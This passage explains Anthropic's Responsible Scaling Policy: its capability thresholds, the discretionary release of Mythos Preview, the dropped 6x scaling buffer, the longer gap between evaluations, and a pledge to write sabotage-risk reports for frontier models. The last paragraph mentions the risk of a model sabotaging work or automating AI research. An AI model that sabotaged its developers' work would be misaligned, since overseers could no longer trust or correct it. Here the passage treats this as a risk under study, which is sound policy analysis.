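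Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, addresses only increases in capability. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly" statistically. It does set one numerical threshold for a trend, the doubled rate of progress described earlier, but no error rate for deciding whether progress has reached it.

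Mythos Preview met the "significantly more capable" condition, so the policy required a published analysis. As Anthropic pointed out, the policy didn't require it to withhold the model from general release, so the most important decision, whether to release the model, was discretionary.

Numerical margins are hard to keep to. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin measured in the scale of training. In 2024 the company admitted that it hadn't designed one set of evaluations to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The extra time allows better elicitation, which makes each test more informative, but a jump can go unnoticed for twice as long.

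In at least one case, a developer no longer has to decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold before it applies a particular safeguard, a report on the risk of sabotage. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. It had already promised to write the report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on its judgement about the threshold.
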